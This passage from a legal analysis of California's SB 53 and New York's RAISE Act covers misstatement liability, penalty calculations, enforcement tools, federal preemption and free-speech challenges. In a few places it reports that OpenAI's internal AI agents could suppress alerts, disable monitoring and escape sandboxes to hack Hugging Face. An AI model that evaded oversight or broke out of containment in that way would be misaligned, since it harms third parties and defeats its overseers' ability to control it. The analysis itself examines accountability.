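The agents OpenAI used internally, which it said in October could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, may be a better fit. The exclusion for tests designed to provoke deception would be less likely to apply to internal work. But the state would still have to show that the agents had deceived the company, not just that they could.

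Politico reported that the Hugging Face attack fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, also reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack, and that Wiener, the law's author, called this a mistake. Both accounts are probably right about the duty to report, but they go too far as descriptions of the whole act, because the misstatement clause and the duty to comply with a framework do not depend on a critical safety incident.

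### OpenAI's assurances under the clause

To use the misstatement clause, the state would have to identify specific statements by OpenAI and their dates. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so an assurance from 2024 would not violate it unless OpenAI repeated it this year. The state would also have to show that each statement concerned the management of catastrophic risk. That would be easier to show for a claim about containing models that can hack than for a general claim about product safety.

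The alleged assurance of constant oversight would be the easiest to test. If OpenAI wrote in 2026 that it continuously monitored experiments with dangerous models, and its logs showed that some experiments ran with no human or automated monitoring, the statement would be false. It would also be material, because an outsider would want to know whether the company could notice an escape.

OpenAI would then have to rely on the exemption. After the attack, KPBS reports, the company admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. If the researchers raised this before OpenAI gave the assurance, the company would struggle to show that the assurance was reasonable. If they reached that view only when they studied the attack, OpenAI would have a much better defense.

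The state's phrase "ignored or missed signs" covers two situations that the exemption would treat differently. A company that kept promising strict control when it knew its agents were escaping did not speak in good faith. If the company only missed the signs, it may have been honest, and whether the exemption applies would depend on whether a careful developer would have noticed them.

It is less clear whether the assurance about secure test environments was false or misleading. OpenAI wrote in its Frontier Governance Framework that it sandboxes models and restricts their outside connections by default. The escape shows that the sandbox failed, but not that OpenAI had no sandbox or used different defaults. The statement would be false if OpenAI routinely ran models without those restrictions, and it might be misleading if OpenAI knew that its agents could easily get around them.

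The allegation about internal policies is the hardest to fit into the clause, because breaking a policy is conduct rather than a statement. OpenAI would have made a misstatement only if it had also claimed to be following the policy. The second part of the clause would apply only if the policy belonged to OpenAI's statutory framework, and in that case the state could rely more directly on the duty to comply with the framework.

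### OpenAI's proposal to amend the act

On 21 August, before the state sued, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to The Next Web, OpenAI was the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law. In a LinkedIn post quoted by Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company proposed that developers monitor frontier models "under training or evaluation" for potential serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from circumventing a company's internal controls.

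OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The definition has no casualty or damage threshold, so the attack on Hugging Face would meet it if the agents could have compromised confidential information there. The word "could" means the definition would also cover some failed attacks.

The definition is narrow in other ways. It would not cover an agent that shut down a hospital's computers without exposing confidential information, or one that disabled only OpenAI's own monitors, although the separate proposal on internal controls might help in the second case.

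OpenAI's quoted proposal would also require developers to monitor for these incidents, but it doesn't expressly require them to report what they find. A developer could therefore comply with it and still not tell the state about an attack that injured nobody. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for the law to force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

The Next Web reported that Nathan Calvin of Encode, which helped draft SB 53, welcomed the specific request and thought it useful for OpenAI to tell policymakers that a model can be dangerous before it is released. The outlet also reported a more cynical view from Business Insider's Pranav Dixit, that OpenAI gets to advertise how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Both views could be true, and OpenAI's motive does not affect whether the gap in the law exists.

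### Whether OpenAI had opposed SB 53

Reports differ on how much of a reversal the proposal was for OpenAI. The Next Web says OpenAI once "fought" SB 53, but it also reports that the company fought the 2024 bill, SB 1047, and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. Engadget dates OpenAI's opposition to 2024, which also fits SB 1047, since SB 53 was a 2025 bill.

The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports conflicting accounts of OpenAI's position on SB 53. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had not opposed the bill and had only submitted comments about harmonizing it with other standards. Calvin said OpenAI had written to Newsom seeking to "gut" the bill by removing all its requirements for companies that worked with the federal government on evaluating AI.

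These accounts partly overlap, because a company can ask for harmonization that would exempt it from most of a law. Diario TI found that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom did not expressly mention SB 53, and concluded that the company had changed its emphasis rather than withdrawn a documented opposition. The evidence supports saying that OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and sought looser rules while SB 53 was pending, but not that it formally opposed SB 53.

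### The response from lawmakers

OpenAI made its proposal in the final days of California's legislative session, and The Next Web reported that it might be too late. As of late November 2026, the legislature does not appear to have amended the act.

On 4 September, Wiener joined Bores and Daniel Didech, who authored Illinois's SB 315, in asking the leading AI companies to negotiate a joint framework for the pace of development. They wanted independent third parties to verify it. KTVU quotes the three as saying that the proposal was a response to technology likely to move faster than governments could, not a replacement for government action. Later that month, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on AI safety.

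The Assembly held an oversight hearing on SB 53 on 27 October. Leathley (2026), in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, reports that lawmakers questioned executives and experts about cases in which companies had lost control of AI agents. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, promised a comprehensive package of bills when the legislature returned. Leathley also cites a Politico report that Anthropic wrote to Newsom in October arguing that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks. This power would go well beyond the monitoring OpenAI requested, and would resemble the power to stop a release, which New York dropped from its original bill.

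Legislators could close part of the reporting gap with a much smaller change. SB 53's whistleblower chapter has its own definition of a critical safety incident, which includes unauthorized access to model weights that damages property, even if nobody is hurt. The reporting rules don't cover property damage from weight theft, and neither definition covers property damage from loss of control. If the legislature added property damage to the reporting rule on loss of control, a developer whose escaped agents damaged another company's systems would have to tell the state within 15 days.

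## Who enforces the duties and what a violation costs

A large developer that violates SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act risks a civil penalty, which only the state's attorney general can sue to recover. The maximum penalty is small compared with the revenue of the companies covered. Neither act's penalty section provides for a court order, which could do more to stop a dangerous practice.

### The penalty sections

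Section 22757.15, as the California Legislature enacted it, lists four grounds for a penalty:

- failing to publish a required document, or send it to the state, in compliant form;
- making a statement that violates the misstatement clause;
- failing to report a critical safety incident;
- failing to comply with the developer's own framework.

The amount depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Section 1427 of the RAISE Act, as printed by the New York State Senate (2026), uses the same four grounds and the same maximum for a first violation, but allows up to $3 million for each later one. It also states that the act gives private parties no right to sue.

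Suppose a company publishes its framework a month late, skips two promised tests, tells reporters that it ran both, and never reports a critical safety incident. If each of these counts as one violation, the company has committed five. The table shows the most it could owe. It also includes the original RAISE bill, assuming all five would have violated that text too.

| Text | First violation | Each later violation | Five violations | Share of $500 million in revenue |
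|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | $5 million | 1% |
| Amended RAISE Act | $1 million | $3 million | $13 million | 2.6% |
| Original RAISE bill | $10 million | $30 million | $130 million | 26% |

California and New York could both sue over the same conduct. Neither act gives credit for a penalty paid in the other state, so the combined maximum is $18 million.

A company covered by either enacted law must have had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, so 1% and 2.6% are the highest possible shares of revenue for these five violations. The original bill had no revenue threshold, so its share could have been higher than 26% for a company that earned less. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, $13 million is about six hours' revenue. If skipping a six-week outside test let that company start earning $10 million a week six weeks sooner, it would bring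 in $60 million, so a $1 million penalty would not make the test worth running. Bad publicity might, especially if business customers rely on the company's safety claims. The original bill's penalties would have been a significant expense even without the publicity.

### What counts as one violation

Neither act defines "violation", and the definition could matter more than the dollar limits. If a company promises in its framework to monitor its internal AI agents continuously, then leaves 40 of them unmonitored for ten days, that could count as one violation, 40 (one per agent) or 400 (one per agent per day).

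| Method of counting | Violations | California maximum | New York maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One broken promise | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each day | 10 | $10 million | $28 million |
| Each agent | 40 | $40 million | $118 million |
| Each agent on each day | 400 | $400 million | $1.198 billion |

California courts have had to decide how to count violations under consumer law. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the state's Supreme Court counted one violation for each person to whom the sellers had made misrepresentations, not one for each misrepresentation. That method suits a sales pitch better than a failure to monitor an AI agent, which may have no identifiable victim. For a false statement on a website, counting each reader could produce millions of violations. Because the penalty must reflect severity, a court could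 keep the total reasonable by setting a low amount per violation. The constitutional ban on excessive fines would also limit the total.

New York's higher maximum applies to a "subsequent" violation, which could mean any violation after the first, as the tables assume, or only one that a company commits after a court has penalized it. On the second reading, five violations in a first lawsuit would cost at most $5 million, the same as in California.

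### Small developers and court orders

The penalty sections of both acts apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that hides a critical safety incident violates both acts but faces no penalty under those sections.

SB 53's penalty section does not let the state seek an injunction, regardless of the developer's size. Suppose the attorney general learns that a company is about to release a model without the biological weapons test its framework promises. Under that section, the state could only sue for money after the release. The New York State Senate's original bill let the attorney general ask for "injunctive or declaratory relief", meaning an order to act or stop acting, or a formal ruling on what the law requires.

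General state laws could partly fill both gaps. California's Unfair Competition Law applies to practices that other statutes make unlawful, so the attorney general could use it against a developer of any size that breaches SB 53. A court can issue an order against anyone who engages, or proposes to engage, in the practice, which would cover Friday's release.

The civil penalty under that law is much smaller, at $2,500 per violation. California is seeking that amount from each defendant for each violation in its suit over the Hugging Face attack, IBTimes UK reports. The suit names two defendants, so the state would have to prove 200 violations by each to reach the $1 million available for a single violation of SB 53.

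The Unfair Competition Law also lets more plaintiffs sue. District attorneys can use it, as can private parties who have lost money or property because of the unlawful practice, although private parties cannot collect civil penalties. SB 53 reserves only "a civil penalty described in this section" to the attorney general. A company that paid to repair its servers after an AI agent broke in might therefore sue the agent's developer for an injunction, citing a breach of SB 53 as the unlawful practice.

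The state has the better argument for injunctions under the Unfair Competition Law, because section 5 of SB 53 preserves "any rights or remedies under existing law" and the Unfair Competition Law already existed when the legislature wrote that sentence. A developer could object that SB 53 expressly provides injunctions for whistleblowers who suffer retaliation, so legislators must have meant to leave them out elsewhere.

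New York has similar but less convenient tools. Section 63(12) of its Executive Law lets the attorney general seek an injunction against repeated or persistent illegality in business. The state could use it against a company that had skipped its monthly tests all year, but might struggle to use it against a planned first breach. Section 349 of the General Business Law lets the attorney general act against someone who is about to engage in a deceptive practice. It would apply most clearly if the company were telling customers that it had run the test. The RAISE Act also preserves existing remedies, though a developer would point out that legislators deleted an express power to seek injunctions.

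An order to follow a framework can enforce only what the framework says. If a judge blocked the release until the company ran its test, the company could try to amend the framework to drop the test. A public nuisance claim, which California has also made against OpenAI, doesn't have this weakness because it depends on the danger to the public, not on what the company promised. But the state would have to prove that the danger was substantial and unreasonable, which is harder than showing that a company skipped a test.

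### How a breach could come to light

Most breaches of a framework happen inside the company, so an employee will often be the first person able to report one. Suppose a safety tester tells the attorney general that her company has canceled its promised monthly tests, and the company fires her two weeks later. Under SB 53's whistleblower chapter, she has to show that her report probably contributed to the firing. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her anyway. A court can grant her temporary protection, which stays in force during an appeal. When deciding whether to grant it, the court must consider whether the firing would discourage other employees from reporting. If she wins, the court can award her attorney's fees.

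The chapter protects only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. An accountant who noticed that the company had stopped paying its outside testing laboratory would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. A contractor might have no protection under either law.

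Internal reports can also become evidence of what a company knew. A large developer must give an anonymous whistleblower monthly updates on its investigation and share complaints every quarter with its officers and directors, except those a complaint accuses. If directors received a complaint in March that tests had been canceled, the company could hardly claim in June that it honestly believed it was running them.

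The duty to keep redacted text for five years would help the state show that a company had hidden a poor test result by calling it a trade secret. But the duty covers only information redacted from published documents. Unlike the original RAISE bill, neither act requires a company to keep the test records that support its framework or transparency report.

The state may also have much less than five years to use this evidence. SB 53 sets no deadline for suing. California's general deadline for suing over penalties owed to the state is one year, compared with four years under the Unfair Competition Law. If the one-year limit applies and runs from the breach, a claim for a penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex could expire in early 2027.

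An official can detect a breach by comparing the confidential summaries of risks from internal use with the framework. For example, if a developer promises monthly sabotage tests in its framework but describes only one in its summary for April to June, two tests are missing. In New York, the office that receives the summaries must consider sending them to the attorney general. California's act lets the Office of Emergency Services pass on incident reports and whistleblowers' reports but does not mention passing on these summaries, and the office must let only staff with "a specific need to know" see them. California's attorney general, the only official who can sue for the penalty, might therefore never see the summary that reveals a violation.

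A subpoena can fill that gap once the state has a reason to investigate. Attorney General Bonta's office served one on OpenAI on 29 September 2026, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The department said it was also monitoring the whole AI industry's compliance with California law. A subpoena doesn't guarantee full answers, as the office's dispute with OpenAI illustrates. But the state can take sworn testimony during an investigation and ask a court to enforce a subpoena without first suing the company.

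### The executive order and the FTC

In Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, President Trump told the US attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also denied part of a federal broadband grant program to states with "onerous" AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), arguing that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws".

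Butler is right that the order does not cancel either act. The Constitution, federal statutes, treaties, and regulations that agencies issue under powers Congress gave them override conflicting state law. The task force therefore has to persuade a court that a state law conflicts with one of these. The Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, but Colorado replaced that law in May 2026 before any court ruled, so the case set no precedent for California or New York.

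A challenger could argue that either law unduly burdens commerce between states. SB 53 is more vulnerable to this argument than New York's act because it has no clause limiting it to models with a connection to the state. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court upheld a California rule on pork sold in the state even though the rule mainly affected farmers elsewhere. A challenger to SB 53 would therefore need to show more than effects outside California.

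On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted to seek comments on a proposed policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be preempted "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even if its theory is correct, the FTC would have to identify a federal rule that conflicts with publishing a safety framework. A general federal ban on deceptive business practices seems to support the misstatement clause.

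The federal government can also limit SB 53 through its contracts, because the act does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. If a defense contract prohibited a company from disclosing how it had tested a model, the company could leave the tests out of its transparency report. New York's act has no equivalent exception, although its redaction rule might allow the same omission on national security grounds.

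### Bills in Congress

Congress has more power than the president to override the two acts, but has been reluctant to use it. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have preempted state laws for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

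The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced on 23 July, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as the state laws. According to Broadband Breakfast, section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning incident reports, outside audits or openness about risk. Incident reports and openness about risk are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

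If "new" means obligations that states adopt after the federal law passes, both existing acts might remain in force, but California could not later add an audit requirement to SB 53. If it means any obligation that the federal law does not impose, much of both acts could be preempted.

Trahan later proposed a much narrower form of preemption, called "floor preemption", in an outline of 19 November. It would override only state laws that protect the public less than the federal bill does. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may advance this version without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and take control in January, which makes floor preemption more likely, though Trump could still veto the bill.

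A federal floor would create disputes over which state rules survive. Suppose the federal law required outside audits but gave developers ten days to report an incident. New York's 72-hour deadline would be more protective, but its act doesn't require audits. The deadline would survive if courts compared the laws one provision at a time, but New York's act could be preempted if they compared the laws as a whole. Trahan's office had not released the full text by late November, so it is unclear which comparison she intends.

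Industry groups want a single national rule mainly because different state rules are costly to follow. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, warned that states could define AI products differently and that the costs would fall hardest on smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. These arguments apply better to state AI laws in general than to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which share most of their definitions and reserve their heaviest duties for companies with high revenue.

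Supporters of state laws answer that Congress has not acted and that the technology changes quickly. At the same debate, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, said of the proposed three-year limit, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Butler argued that Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve any direct conflicts.

Even supporters of state authority may not defend these two acts. The National Governors Association wants the federal government to oversee risks of national and international scope, while states govern how people use AI in areas they already regulate (PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). Fiefia also assigned catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, although his proposal in Utah would require companies to publish safety protocols. Under that division,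 the federal government would handle an attack on a national power grid, which is the sort of risk a frontier AI framework has to cover.

### Compelled publication and the First Amendment

The First Amendment limits a state's power to make companies speak, so a developer could challenge the duty to publish a framework. NetChoice raised this objection to New York's original bill. Courts review disclosure requirements most leniently when they cover "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a business's services, a standard from the US Supreme Court's decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985).

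Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California would help a challenger. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court blocked a requirement that online companies write reports on how their services might harm children and how they would reduce those harms. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it sided with a social media company that objected to reporting how it defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A developer could argue that the duty to publish a framework also forces it to give opinions on a disputed subject, since experts disagree about which AI capabilities are catastrophic.

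California could answer that those laws put pressure on companies to restrict other people's lawful speech, while SB 53 concerns the safety of a product. The act also does not dictate an opinion, since a company may write that it thinks catastrophic risk is very unlikely, as long as it describes its protocols and follows them. This makes the duty to describe tests and security measures fairly easy to defend. The duty to justify a material change to the framework is harder to defend, because a justification is closer to an opinion than a fact.

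The misstatement clause raises a free speech problem because it covers newspaper articles and political debates as well as commercial speech. States can ban misleading commercial speech, so a false claim in a sales presentation has little protection. But if a chief executive wrote in an article opposing a new bill that his company's models posed no catastrophic risk, a court would probably treat the article as political speech and protect it much more strongly. The state could reduce this problem by using the clause only against specific factual claims, such as a claim that the company had completed a test.

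Both acts are severable, so if a court struck down one provision, the others would remain in force as far as possible. If only the duty to publish were struck down, a large developer would still have to write a framework and follow it. But the public could no longer check the company's conduct against the framework, and the attorney general might need a subpoena to see it.
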